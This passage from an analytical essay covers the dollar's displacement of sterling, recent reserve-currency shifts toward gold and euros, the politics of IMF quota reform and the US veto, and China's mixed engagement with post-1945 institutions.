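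Triffin never explained where his estimates came from, and central banks did not publish which currencies they held. Eichengreen and Flandreau (2009), in *The rise and fall of the dollar*, used the banks' archives instead. Their figures for 1929 cover 16 countries that together held $1.9 billion, about three-quarters of the world's foreign-exchange reserves. In unbroken records for the 1920s from Italy, Norway, Spain and Switzerland, the dollar passed sterling around 1924. Adding five more countries gave a date between 1924 and 1926. France, which held about half of the world's foreign exchange, briefly returned sterling to first place by buying large amounts of it in 1926 and 1927, but soon began selling it for gold.

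Britain left the gold standard in 1931 and the United States devalued the dollar in 1933. Central banks sold both currencies, and foreign exchange fell from 36 percent of their total reserves in 1929–30 to 8 percent in 1932. Those that rebuilt their holdings mostly chose sterling, which recovered and led for the rest of the decade, as Triffin had said, although he was wrong about the 1920s.

Trade credit and international bonds also shifted to the dollar early. In *The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England* (2010), Flandreau and Eichengreen date the shift in trade credit to the First World War and the years just after it. They attribute it partly to the Federal Reserve, which acted as a market maker, always ready to buy or sell. Livia Chiţu, Eichengreen and Arnaud Mehl found in *When did the dollar overtake sterling as the leading international currency?* (2014) that the dollar was ahead in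 international bonds by 1929, mainly because American financial markets had developed so quickly.

Reserve currencies probably have network effects that level off once a currency is large enough. In Eichengreen and Flandreau's data, the dollar and sterling together made up about 97 percent of reserves in 1929. The French franc had large gold reserves behind it, but its share was only about 0.2 percent, even leaving out France's own holdings. The market had room for two currencies but hardly any for a third, so the data don't support the claim in the working-paper version of their study that network effects "do not apply in the reserve currency domain".

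The war also makes the interwar evidence harder to apply to peacetime. It disrupted trade and finance in London and turned the United States into a major lender, so many people had a reason to switch to the dollar at about the same time. This corresponds to a coordinated move in the example, which can succeed even when network effects are strong.

### Sterling's managed retreat

Sterling made up more than four-fifths of the world's foreign-exchange reserves in 1947, according to the economic historian Catherine Schenk, who wrote *The Decline of Sterling* (2010). Few countries had chosen to hold so much. Britain had paid for part of the Second World War by running up debts in London to India, Egypt and others, and then limited how fast they could spend the money.

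Many of these creditors belonged to the sterling area, a group of mostly Commonwealth countries and colonies. Its members fixed their currencies to the pound, kept most of their reserves in London and restricted spending in dollars. In return, they had easier access to British capital. Britain devalued the pound by 30 percent in 1949, and by the mid-1950s the dollar had overtaken sterling again.

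In November 1967 Britain devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40, so the sterling reserves of other governments lost a seventh of their dollar value, and several governments began to sell. In the Basle agreements of September 1968, a group of central banks and the Bank for International Settlements gave Britain a $2 billion line of credit to cover withdrawals. Britain guaranteed the dollar value of most official sterling holdings, and each sterling-area country promised to keep a minimum share of its reserves in pounds. The lenders helped partly because a collapse of sterling might have started a run on the dollar.

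By 1968, network effects alone could no longer keep countries using sterling, and Britain had to pay them to stay. The sterling area effectively ended in June 1972, when Britain floated the pound and extended its exchange controls to most of the other members. The Basle agreements, which had made the retreat from sterling orderly but had not stopped it, lapsed in 1974.

Holders of sterling had been able to switch to the dollar, the currency of a larger economy with deep financial markets. When the dollar also lost value in the early 1970s, its holders had no comparable alternative. West Germany and Japan had the strongest currencies of the 1970s, but both discouraged foreigners from holding them.

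### The dollar's slow slide

The dollar has faced an easier test than sterling did, because the American economy has lost much less ground than Britain's did. The American share of world output, at market exchange rates, fell from a little over 30 percent in 2001 to a little over 20 percent in 2011, and has since recovered to about a quarter. The dollar's share of reserves peaked at over 72 percent in 2001 and had fallen to 56.8 percent by the end of 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Dollar's grip on global reserves slips to lowest level this century*. Relative economic decline is unlikely to be the main cause of that fall, because the dollar's share kept falling while America's share of output was rising.

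| Year | Largest shares of foreign-exchange reserves |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Sterling 64 percent, French franc 15, German mark 15 |
| 1913 | Sterling 48 percent, franc 31, mark 15 |
| 1929 | Dollar and sterling together 97 percent, with the dollar ahead |
| 2001 | Dollar over 72 percent |
| Mid-2026 | Dollar 56.7 percent, euro 20.6 |

Sterling had lost a quarter of its share by 1913, when it was still the undisputed leading currency. The dollar has lost a little over a fifth of its share since 2001. The figures before 1914 come from the economist Peter Lindert, as Eichengreen and Flandreau report them.

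The dollar's share of reserves began falling long before the Trump administration, and Brooks, in *Trends in Global FX Reserve Management*, finds that the decline mostly benefited smaller currencies such as the Australian and Canadian dollars, rather than the euro. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, found that changes in a small number of countries' reserves accounted for much of the 2.8-point fall between 2015 and 2019.

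Exchange rates also affect these shares. Suppose a central bank holds $60 and euros worth $40. If the euro rises by 10 percent, the bank's euros are worth $44, and the dollar's share of its reserves falls from 60 to 57.7 percent even though the bank has sold no dollars. In the second quarter of 2025, the dollar's share of world reserves fell from 57.79 to 56.32 percent, and the IMF's *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025) attributed nearly all of the fall to exchange rates.

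The dollar's share of the world's $13.22 trillion in reserves fell from 57.18 to 56.70 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The euro's share rose to 20.6 percent, its highest since 2014, and the IMF attributed the rise mainly to active purchases, according to ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Bank of America* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that reserve managers moved almost a full percentage point of their assets from dollars to euros that quarter. That would be roughly $130 billion. One quarter does not establish a trend, but exchange rates cannot explain this shift as they did the one in 2025.

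Reserves are also a shrinking part of what governments hold abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) points out that official reserves have barely grown in ten years, while state banks and public pension funds have bought huge amounts of foreign assets. China's banks report $3.3 trillion in gross foreign assets, about as much as its central bank holds. About 70 percent of its commercial banks' offshore foreign-currency assets are in dollars, compared with 55 percent of its official reserves in 2019, the last year for which China disclosed the figure. Looking only at reserves could therefore overstate how far China has moved away from the dollar.

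### Sanctions, tariffs and gold

In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, including euros, pounds and yen as well as dollars. A government that fears sanctions therefore gains little by swapping dollars for euros, and is safer holding gold in its own vaults. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 tonnes in 2025. The ECB finds that the larger buyers tend to be in regions where conflict is more likely. Poland was the largest official buyer in 2025, so fear of war matters as well as fear of Western sanctions.

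By the end of 2025, gold made up 27 percent of official reserves (gold and foreign exchange combined), compared with 22 percent for US Treasury bonds. Most of the increase in gold's share came from its higher price. At the gold price of two years earlier, gold would have made up 16 percent and Treasuries 26 percent. Gold also pays no interest, and governments generally have to sell it before they can pay for imports. Gold can therefore replace some of the dollar's use as a store of value, but little of the dollar's use in trade.

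The tariffs did more visible damage in financial markets than in reserves. Investors normally buy dollars and Treasuries when they are frightened, but after the announcement of 2 April 2025 the dollar and Treasury prices both fell. Even so, the ECB estimates that foreign investors valued the safety and convenience of Treasuries at about 1.9 percentage points of yield throughout 2025, the same as the year before. The figure for German government bonds was about 0.9. Fewer than 10 percent of central banks in a mid-2025 survey said the tariffs had affected their choice of reserves.

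Central banks' plans have since changed more than their holdings. A 2026 survey of 90 central banks and public funds was the first in which more planned to reduce their dollars over the next decade than to add to them (Mann, 2026, *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars*). La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026) reports that 5 percent of reserve managers were considering buying more dollars, 16 percent more euros and 32 percent more gold. Central banks that plan to hold fewer dollars are like the users in the example who would like to leave but have not yet found it worthwhile to go alone.

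The euro is the only challenger with about 20 percent of the market, and its share of international use is already about 5 points above the euro area's share of world output. The euro area still lacks a large common stock of safe government debt, because member states mostly borrow separately, and its capital markets remain divided along national lines. In February 2026 the ECB opened a permanent facility through which central banks worldwide can borrow euros in a crisis. The Federal Reserve's support for the dollar a century ago suggests that such backing can help a currency, but the dollar also depended on large American financial markets.

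### Why the renminbi has gained so little

In October 2016 the IMF added China's currency, the renminbi, to the basket that sets the value of its reserve asset, the special drawing right. The renminbi made up about 1 percent of the world's foreign-exchange reserves then and makes up about 2 percent ten years later, although China is the world's largest exporter.

Membership of the basket was a mark of approval, but it did not oblige any central bank to hold renminbi. Reserve managers need to be able to sell quickly and take their money out, above all in a crisis, and China restricts moving money across its borders. The Atlantic Council's *The IMF’s boost to China’s currency is costing the world* (2026) also blames these controls for the disappointing results. Removing them would make the renminbi more attractive to foreigners, but it would also weaken Beijing's hold over the exchange rate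 and let savers move their money out. The renminbi is worse than the dollar as a reserve currency even before we count network effects, so coordinated switching would not help it much.

The renminbi has done better as a means of payment than as a reserve currency. It was on one side of almost 9 percent of foreign-exchange trades in April 2025, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. The ECB cites reports that some ships paid in renminbi or crypto-assets to pass through the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war in the Middle East. In February 2026, President Xi Jinping called for the renminbi to become a global reserve currency. A country under sanctions may be glad to be paid in renminbi, but accepting payment is a weaker commitment than keeping savings in the currency.

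### Lock-in without promises

The dollar's role has the same kind of lock-in as a lasting regime. Like the cooperation in Williamson's model, it can outlast the conditions that created it.

States are usually tempted to break the rules they share in a way that currency users are not. A country that has agreed to low tariffs might gain by raising its own while its partners keep theirs low, but a central bank gains nothing by secretly abandoning the dollar while everyone else uses it. Krasner would not have counted the use of the dollar as a regime, because users keep to it only while it suits them. The dollar's survival after 1971 is therefore weak evidence that states will keep burdensome rules once the founder cannot enforce them. It is better evidence about arrangements such as technical standards, where members mainly want to match one another.

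As the dollar's issuer, the United States has promises to keep. It must repay its bonds and let foreigners sell them, and in past panics the Federal Reserve has lent dollars to foreign central banks. Breaking these promises would be defection, and users might not react in proportion. In the example, an incumbent with 80 percent of users can become worse by 5 without losing any of them. If it becomes worse by 7, every user has a reason to leave, and each departure strengthens the case for the next. So American policy may have harmed the dollar even though its share was stable in 2025. A sudden act, such as stopping a large foreign holder from selling its Treasuries, would be more dangerous than a gradual loss of trust because it would give many holders a reason to leave at once.

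## Why does voting power in the IMF lag behind the world economy?

The IMF took on new work within a few years of losing its exchange-rate rules, but control over that work has shifted much more slowly. China produces about 17 percent of the world's output but has about 6 percent of the votes. Changing the shares requires the agreement of members with 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has more than 15 percent, so it can block any change. The IMF is therefore a good test of whether an organisation can adapt to its founder's relative decline when the founder has to approve the changes.

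### How quotas become votes

The IMF measures each member's subscription, or quota, in special drawing rights (SDRs), each worth about $1.34 in December 2023. A member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member. Basic votes make up about 5.5 percent of the total and slightly favour small countries. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, reports that Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes. The quota accounts for 3,007 of these votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. Ethiopia therefore has 0.06 percent of the quotas but 0.09 percent of the votes.

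Members agreed on the current formula for quotas in 2008. It combines four measures, each as a share of the world total:

(0.50 × output + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Output is a blend, weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from abroad. Variability measures how much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a rough guide to how much it might need to borrow. The exponent shifts some quota share from large countries to small ones, so a country that scores 20 times as high as another gets a share only about 17 times as large.

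The quota formula is only a guide, and members negotiate the final figures. The formula would give China about twice its actual quota. Besides voting power, a quota affects what a member pays in and how much it can borrow. According to the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April, members disagree about whether the formula still meets the standards set for it, such as simplicity and broad acceptability.

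The output shares in this table are rounded IMF estimates for 2025.

| Member | Percent of IMF votes | Percent of world output, market rates | Percent of world output, purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5 | 26 | 15 |
| Japan | 6.1 | 4 | 3 |
| China | 6.1 | 17 | 20 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 4 | 3 |
| France | 4.0 | 3 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Italy | 3.0 | 2 | 2 |
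| India | 2.6 | 4 | 8 |

At market exchange rates, the United States has too few votes for its output. Japan and the large European members have too many, so they would be the obvious ones to give up votes to China, but they have little reason to do so.

### The American veto

Changing quotas or amending the IMF's founding Articles requires 85 percent of the votes. The United States can block either change alone, because the other members together hold 83.5 percent. Most other decisions, including loans, need only a simple majority, so the US veto mainly protects the existing distribution of power.

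The United States started with about a third of the votes in the IMF. In 1978, when its share was nearing 20 percent, members raised the threshold for amendments from 80 to 85 percent of the votes, so the United States kept its veto even as it declined and gave up votes.

Groups of members can also block a change. Germany, France, Britain and Italy together have 16.4 percent of the votes. The original five BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have about 14.2 percent, just short of a veto, but the ten countries in the group in 2025 had almost 17 percent. The members of such a group would all have to vote the same way, whereas the United States can block a change alone.

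The veto also limits how far the others can raise China's quota. Suppose all quotas add up to 100 units and members agree to add 50 more. In the last two rows of the table, China receives extra units and the other members split the rest in proportion to their existing quotas.

| | United States | China | All others | American share of quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 17.4 | 6.4 | 76.2 | 17.4% |
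| Everyone gets 50 percent more | 26.1 | 9.6 | 114.3 | 17.4% |
| China gets a tenth of the total | 25.1 | 15.0 | 109.9 | 16.7% |
| China gets a sixth of the total | 23.2 | 25.0 | 101.8 | 15.5% |

A uniform 50 percent increase raises every quota and the total by the same proportion, so no country's share changes. In the last row, China's share of quotas matches its share of world output. The American quota still grows, but its share falls to 15.5 percent, which gives the United States about 14.7 percent of the votes, too few for a veto. The United States could keep 17.4 percent of the quotas only if the members other than China and itself accepted a drop in their combined share from 76.2 to 65.9 percent.

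### Three reviews and one realignment

The IMF's Articles of Agreement require a general review of quotas at least every five years. In December 2010, at the end of the 14th review, the IMF's governors agreed to double quotas and shift more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing countries. China's vote share would rise from 3.8 to 6.1 percent. The United States would lose about a quarter of a point but keep its veto. It could cover most of its larger quota with money it had already promised to lend the IMF.

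American law requires Congress to approve a change in the country's quota. The Obama administration waited until after the 2012 election to ask for approval. In 2014 Senate leaders attached the reform to an aid bill for Ukraine, then dropped it when Republicans in the House of Representatives objected. On 17 December 2015, the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015) proposed giving members another six months to consent. Congress approved the reform the next day as part of a large spending bill. According to the IMF, the linked amendment on the election of its board took effect on 26 January 2016.

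Congress delayed the reform, although the president had negotiated it and wanted it. The United States could easily afford it, so the delay was not a result of relative decline, and the president's support means it was not a clear case of founder defection either. A weak state that relies on an American promise has to consider Congress as well as the president, as European governments had learned in 1920.

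The 15th quota review ended in February 2020 without an increase. The first Trump administration thought the IMF had enough money and preferred to expand the New Arrangements to Borrow. These are standing credit lines from members, which give the IMF more to lend without changing anyone's votes. Congress approved the American part of the expansion in March 2020.

In December 2023 members concluded the 16th review by agreeing to raise every member's quota by 50 percent, or $320 billion in total. According to the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023), they left quota shares unchanged because they disagreed too much about the quota formula and the scope of a realignment. Governors with 92.86 percent of the votes supported the increase. The United States must have been among them, because the remaining 7.14 percent is less than half its share of the votes.

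Although members voted for the increase, it takes effect only once members with at least 85 percent of the quotas consent in writing. The first deadline for consent was 15 November 2024. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not consented, and without it the other members could reach only 82.6 percent.

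The IMF's board has extended the deadline by six months at a time, first to May 2025, then to November 2025 and May 2026. On 8 May 2026, it extended the deadline again, to 15 November 2026. A month before that date, Treasury Secretary Bessent was still seeking Congress's approval, Newsroom America reported. It is unclear whether the board has since granted a fifth extension.

The IMF can tolerate the delay in ratifying the 16th review because its creditors have kept their loans in place. By October 2025, 36 of 42 lenders had extended their bilateral agreements, and the absence of the other six reduced the IMF's lending capacity by only about 2 percent. China provides 10.9 percent of this bilateral lending and 8.7 percent of the New Arrangements to Borrow, but it has only 6.4 percent of the quotas, and its loans do not earn it votes. In October 2024 China called for full ratification of the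 16th review, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2024), although raising all quotas by the same percentage would not increase its share.

### The next realignment

The governors had asked for possible approaches to a realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) noted that ministers later postponed this to spring 2026 and settled for "a set of principles to guide future discussions". The Articles' deadline for the 17th review, 15 December 2025, passed before they had these principles.

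In April 2026, members adopted principles that call for quotas to better reflect members' positions in the world economy. The principles also call for gradual reform, protection for the poorest members, and no "excessive change" in any country's share in a single review. They contain no numbers or date. China could gain under them, but a jump from 6.4 percent to a sixth of the quotas would almost certainly count as excessive.

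By October 2026 the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026). The G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates on monetary issues, wanted protection for small members. In its spring communiqué (G-24, 2026), it had already called for timely completion of the 16th review.

Bessent also supports a new formula and a realignment that reflects members' economic positions. But he says that the IMF already has enough money and that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more. These positions conflict in practice, because members usually change quota shares by agreeing to an overall increase and dividing it unequally. The IMF cannot cut a member's quota without that member's consent, so shares are hard to change if members see no need for an increase.

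### What the rising powers built

While the 2010 reform awaited approval by Congress, China and the other BRICS countries founded three bodies of their own. East Asian governments already had the Chiang Mai Initiative, a network of currency swaps that they started in 2000 and turned into a single agreement in 2010.

| Institution | Started | Size | Lending by mid-2025 | Ties to the IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
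| Chiang Mai arrangement | 2000 | $240 billion in pledges | None under the single agreement | Members can draw 40 percent of their limit without an IMF programme |
| New Development Bank | 2015 | $100 billion authorised capital | About $40 billion approved | None formally |
| BRICS reserve arrangement | 2015 | $100 billion in pledges | None | Members can draw 30 percent of their limit without an IMF programme |
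| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) | 2016 | $100 billion authorised capital | Over $60 billion approved | None formally, but it finances some projects with the World Bank |

The New Development Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) lend for projects such as railways and power lines, as the World Bank does. The New Development Bank's five founders hold equal shares, and none has a veto. In the AIIB, China has roughly 26 percent of the votes and major decisions require 75 percent, so China has a veto much like America's in the IMF. Britain joined the AIIB in 2015 despite American objections, and other European governments followed. By 2025 the AIIB had 110 approved members.

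The BRICS and Chiang Mai reserve arrangements are the closest substitutes for the IMF, because they promise foreign currency to a member that is running out. They are pledges between central banks, with no pooled fund. Under the BRICS arrangement, China pledges $41 billion, Brazil, India and Russia $18 billion each, and South Africa $5 billion. Without an IMF programme, Brazil could draw only $5.4 billion of its $18 billion limit under the BRICS arrangement, and Indonesia could draw about $9.1 billion of its limit of about $22.8 billion under Chiang Mai.

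The lenders wanted these limits. A country in crisis may be unable to repay, and its neighbours may find it awkward to demand spending cuts, so requiring an IMF programme lets the neighbours leave that job to the IMF. When South Korea ran short of dollars in 2008, it used a $30 billion swap line with the US Federal Reserve instead of drawing on Chiang Mai. Countries could then draw only 20 percent of their allotment without an IMF programme, and South Koreans had bitter memories of the one they had accepted in 1997.

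### Did the delay cause them?

In June 2015 Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, blamed Congress for encouraging China to found the AIIB by holding up the IMF reform. When the BRICS leaders signed the agreements for their bank and reserve arrangement in July 2014, they wrote in their joint declaration that they were "disappointed and seriously concerned" that the 2010 reform was still not in force.

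The dates support only part of this claim. Chiang Mai began ten years before the reform, in response to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 and the conditions on IMF loans. The United States and the IMF had opposed Japan's proposal for an Asian monetary fund in 1997. The BRICS leaders started considering a development bank in March 2012, when the target date for the IMF reform was still seven months away. But by the time they signed the agreement to create the bank in 2014, the reform was almost two years late.

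The delay in IMF reform is also a poor explanation for the AIIB because more votes in the IMF would not have paid for roads in Asia or given China a bank that it led. The two banks kept growing after Congress approved the reform, whereas members might have lost interest if the delay had been the main cause. The delay probably made it easier for China and its partners to justify the new institutions and recruit others, but it is less likely to have been the reason they wanted them.

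The political scientist Phillip Lipscy offers a more general explanation in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017). He argues that an institution adapts faster when its members have good alternatives to it, because it then has to give dissatisfied members more influence or become irrelevant. When members lack alternatives, those who benefit from the existing distribution of influence can safely refuse to change it.

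Outside options depend largely on the type of lending. Development lending is easy to enter, because a few countries can set up a bank and lend to one project at a time, and borrowers can combine loans from several sources. Crisis lending works better with a large and varied membership, because countries in one region may all need money at once and exhaust a regional fund. A lender that attaches strict conditions also loses influence if borrowers can get easier terms elsewhere, which gives creditors a reason to work through one institution.

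Lipscy tests the theory by comparing the IMF with the World Bank, which has the same founders, almost the same members and a similar voting system, but faces far more competition. He finds that vote shares in the World Bank have followed changes in members' economies more closely. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but did not reach joint second place in the IMF until the early 1990s. Japan could direct its aid through its own agencies or the Asian Development Bank instead, so its contributions to the World Bank gave it leverage.

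The comparison holds a great deal constant, but one difference is that the World Bank regularly asks rich members to donate to its fund for the poorest countries, which gives them a chance to bargain that they lack in the IMF. One could count this difference as part of Lipscy's explanation or as a rival to it.

China's experience is harder to reconcile with Lipscy's theory. China has about 6 percent of the votes in both the IMF and the World Bank, although it has had far better alternatives to the World Bank's lending than to the IMF's. Perhaps China got more from building its own bank than it could have got by threatening to. If so, outside options can reduce the pressure on the old institution as well as add to it, and it is unclear from the theory which effect will be larger.

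The record of the new bodies fits his view better. The two development banks have together approved about $100 billion, while the two reserve arrangements have lent nothing. Members created all four, but the reserve arrangements, which would compete directly with the IMF, still depend on it for most of the lending they promise. That dependence may also explain why the new bodies have not forced another realignment of voting power. Congress approved the 2010 reform within months of the BRICS arrangement taking effect and Britain joining the AIIB, and embarrassment over these events may have helped. But the next two reviews left vote shares unchanged, although all four institutions were operating by then.

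A single large lender may be a stronger competitor than any of these groups. In *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (2023), Sebastian Horn, Bradley Parks, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch counted $240 billion in Chinese rescue loans to 22 countries between 2000 and 2021, much of it through central-bank swap lines. These loans typically cost borrowers more than the IMF's, and many only helped them keep up payments on earlier debts to Chinese lenders. Still, China arranged them without an 85 percent majority or the approval of the US Congress.

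## Has China joined, reformed or challenged the post-1945 institutions?

China can rescue a country in crisis without the IMF, yet it remains a member and keeps asking for more votes. It also has to choose between working within the existing rules and going around them on trade, human rights and the law of the sea. These choices matter because when a founder declines, the strongest newcomer can support the rules or wreck them, so a regime can outlast its founder's dominance only if that newcomer finds it worth keeping.

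### How a rising state chooses

Ikenberry (2008), in *The Rise of China and the Future of the West*, expected China to keep the post-war order because the order was "hard to overturn and easy to join". Rules against discrimination in trade let a newcomer grow rich inside it. A coalition of wealthy democracies leads it, so a challenger would have to outweigh all of them, not only the United States. Its many organisations offer a rising state posts, votes and legal protection. Gilpin saw a great war as the usual way of replacing an order, but nuclear weapons have made such a war too dangerous.

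One of his precedents was Japan, which never challenged the rules even as its economy grew from 5 percent of the size of America's in the late 1940s to over 60 percent by the early 1990s. But Japan relied on American troops for its defence, so its restraint is a poor guide to China's behaviour. In *The Future of the Liberal World Order*, Ikenberry (2011) went further and argued that China and other rising powers accepted the order's basic principles and wanted only more authority within it.

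In *China in a World of Orders* (2019), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that there are separate orders for military affairs, human rights, trade, the environment and information, rather than a single order to join or overturn. He thinks China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. If so, Ikenberry could be right about trade and wrong about human rights.

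Kastner, Pearson and Rector argue that China's support for a regime depends on how good its outside options are and whether the regime can work without China. Suppose a regime is worth 20 units a year to a rising state, whose contribution is 8. If the state could get only 5 elsewhere, it would lose 15 if the regime failed, so it contributes 8 to prevent that. If it could get 15 elsewhere, it would lose only 5, so contributing 8 is not worthwhile. It then accepts the rules and free-rides if other states can run the regime alone. If they cannot, it can refuse to contribute until they offer a concession worth at least 3.

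A state with no good alternative to an institution would still free-ride if it were certain that others would contribute, so it invests only if it doubts they will. An American withdrawal creates that doubt and makes China harder to do without. On this theory, China should now contribute more where it has no good alternative and bargain harder where it has one.

*China's Strategic Multilateralism* describes China moving from accepting global financial rules to holding out for changes to them, and from holding up climate negotiations to investing in them. A fixed attitude towards the post-1945 order would not explain moves in opposite directions.

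### Joining, and losing cases at the WTO

As recently as the 1960s, Mao Zedong's government opposed nearly every major global institution (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). In October 1971, the UN General Assembly gave Beijing the seat held by the government in Taiwan. The seat came with a Security Council veto, so China gained a great deal while giving up very little. Beijing took over China's membership of the IMF and the World Bank in 1980.

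China applied to join GATT, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), in 1986, but became a WTO member only in December 2001. To join, it had to cut tariffs, open service industries and accept terms that most members did not face. For example, other members could treat it as a non-market economy for 15 years when they calculated anti-dumping duties. Gruber's account, in which states join institutions because being excluded would be worse, fits this case quite well, since China's normal access to the American market had depended on a yearly decision in Washington.

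Other members have since brought about 50 complaints against China at the WTO, and China has brought more than 20 of its own. In 2014 China lost a case over its export quotas and duties on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It dominated world supply and could have kept using that power, but it removed the quotas and duties by May 2015. This would only partly answer Susan Strange, because WTO remedies apply only to future conduct, so China kept the benefits of its earlier restrictions. In other cases it complied very slowly. It lost a ruling on card payments in 2012, but American Express did not get a licence to clear domestic payments until 2020.

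China helped set up a substitute for the WTO's appeals court after the United States disabled the original. Washington blocked the appointment of new judges until, in December 2019, the court could no longer hear appeals. A member that lost a case could then avoid a final ruling by filing an appeal that could not be heard. In 2020 the European Union, China and others agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. China accepted this procedure, under which it could lose, without a hegemon forcing it to. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled against China in an EU case about Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad.

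That September, Premier Li Qiang also announced that China would no longer seek "special and differential treatment", the lenient terms that developing countries can claim in WTO negotiations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Words Without Money* (2026). He still called China a developing country.

### Changing the UN from inside

China's share of the UN's regular budget rose from about 1 percent in 2000 to about 20 percent for 2025–27, just below America's 22 percent. Members' dues depend mainly on national income, so the increase reflects China's economic growth much more than its generosity. The UN has raised China's dues much faster than the IMF has raised its voting share.

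Voluntary payments are better evidence of what a government wants. In *Towards a UN with Chinese characteristics?*, Rosemary Foot and Sebastian Haug report that in 2023 China gave about $40 million in core funding, which UN bodies can spend as they see fit. China ranked 18th, behind Ireland. Foot and Haug take this as a sign that China is wary of independent international officials. They may be right, but core funding made up only about 5 percent of America's UN contributions that year, compared with 2 percent of China's.

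At one time Chinese nationals led four of the UN's specialised agencies. Three of those posts later went to a German, a Colombian and an American, and Chinese nationals remain under-represented among UN staff. Such appointments raise concern because the Charter forbids UN officials to take instructions from any government. Wu Hongbo, who ran the UN's economic and social department from 2012 to 2017, said that on matters of Chinese sovereignty and security, "we will undoubtedly defend our country's interests".

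China has had more effect on the UN's norms. It cast 6 vetoes in the Security Council between 1971 and 2010 and 14 between 2011 and 2024, many of the later ones on Syria. A UN-authorised intervention in Libya had ended with the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi, and Chinese officials had concluded that such mandates endanger governments. China accepts that each state must protect its own people from atrocities, but denies that outsiders have a legal right to intervene when a state fails to do so. In December 2024, with Russia's support, it resisted stronger language on protecting civilians in the mandate for the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

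On human rights, China wants development to come before civil and political liberties. Its voluntary payments to the UN human rights office rose from $100,000 in 2017 to $4 million in 2023, much of it reserved for work on the "right to development". Even this modest sum moved China from 42nd to 18th among the office's donors. China also has support from other states. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang, China's north-western region.

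Krasner's distinction between changes within a regime and changes of the regime applies differently to China's positions on the use of force and on human rights. On the use of force, China is mostly defending the principles of 1945, such as sovereignty and non-interference, against ideas the UN adopted between 1999 and 2005. On human rights, it is trying to change a basic norm, the universality of rights, which goes back to the Universal Declaration of 1948.

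### Maritime law and economic pressure

In January 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified in 1996. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. The convention makes such awards binding, but no institution is responsible for enforcing them. China called the award null and void and has continued to patrol the disputed waters.

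This is its clearest rejection of a post-war rule, although other great powers have behaved similarly. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua and has never ratified the convention on the law of the sea. China's claims are also old. The Loop's *China may be challenging the US-led international order* compares them with those of imperial Japan, which made 13 entirely new territorial demands before 1941, and concludes that China is an incremental revisionist that presses existing claims harder.

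China has been more cooperative on other parts of the same convention. Chatham House's *Engage China to Uphold Multilateralism* (2019) judged China's submissions on deep-sea mining constructive, but noted that it wanted an advantage when commercial mining began. President Trump, by contrast, ordered his government in April 2025 to license mining in international waters without the approval of the UN-backed seabed authority. China's support varies even within one treaty, depending on how each part affects it, so Johnston's orders may need to be divided further.

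Economic coercion is harder to classify because China has usually disguised it. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in April 2020, China imposed duties of about 80 percent on Australian barley and later restricted wine and other goods. Chinese officials said Australia was selling its barley too cheaply. By offering a pretext, they partly acknowledged the norm they were breaking, as Krasner's spies do when they pose as diplomats. Australia took the barley dispute to the WTO, then suspended its case in 2023 in return for a Chinese review, and China lifted the duties that August. The WTO's rules gave the smaller country some leverage, but the duties lasted about three years.

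China acted more openly in 2025. In April, after American tariff increases, it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, and in October it extended its controls to some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. It suspended the October measures for a year as part of a truce with the United States. Both governments defend such controls on national security grounds.

### New initiatives and a mediation body

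Apart from its development banks and its AI organisation, most of what China has created is loosely structured. President Xi has announced four "global initiatives", on development (2021), security (2022), civilisation (2023) and governance (September 2025). The last stresses the sovereign equality of states. *Xiplomacy* (Liu and He, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, reports that nearly 100 countries and organisations have signed documents with China on the development initiative. These documents commit governments to very little.

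China also holds regular summits with groups of African, Latin American and South-East Asian countries. Ng (2026) explains in *Sino-centric Multilateralism* that these stay informal and produce few binding rules, so their members have to keep renegotiating. That flexibility is useful, but it does little to commit members to staying involved. China's engagement with Central and Eastern European countries has already declined. China also hasn't built anything like NATO. It last signed a mutual defence pact in 1961, with North Korea (Chatham House, 2025).

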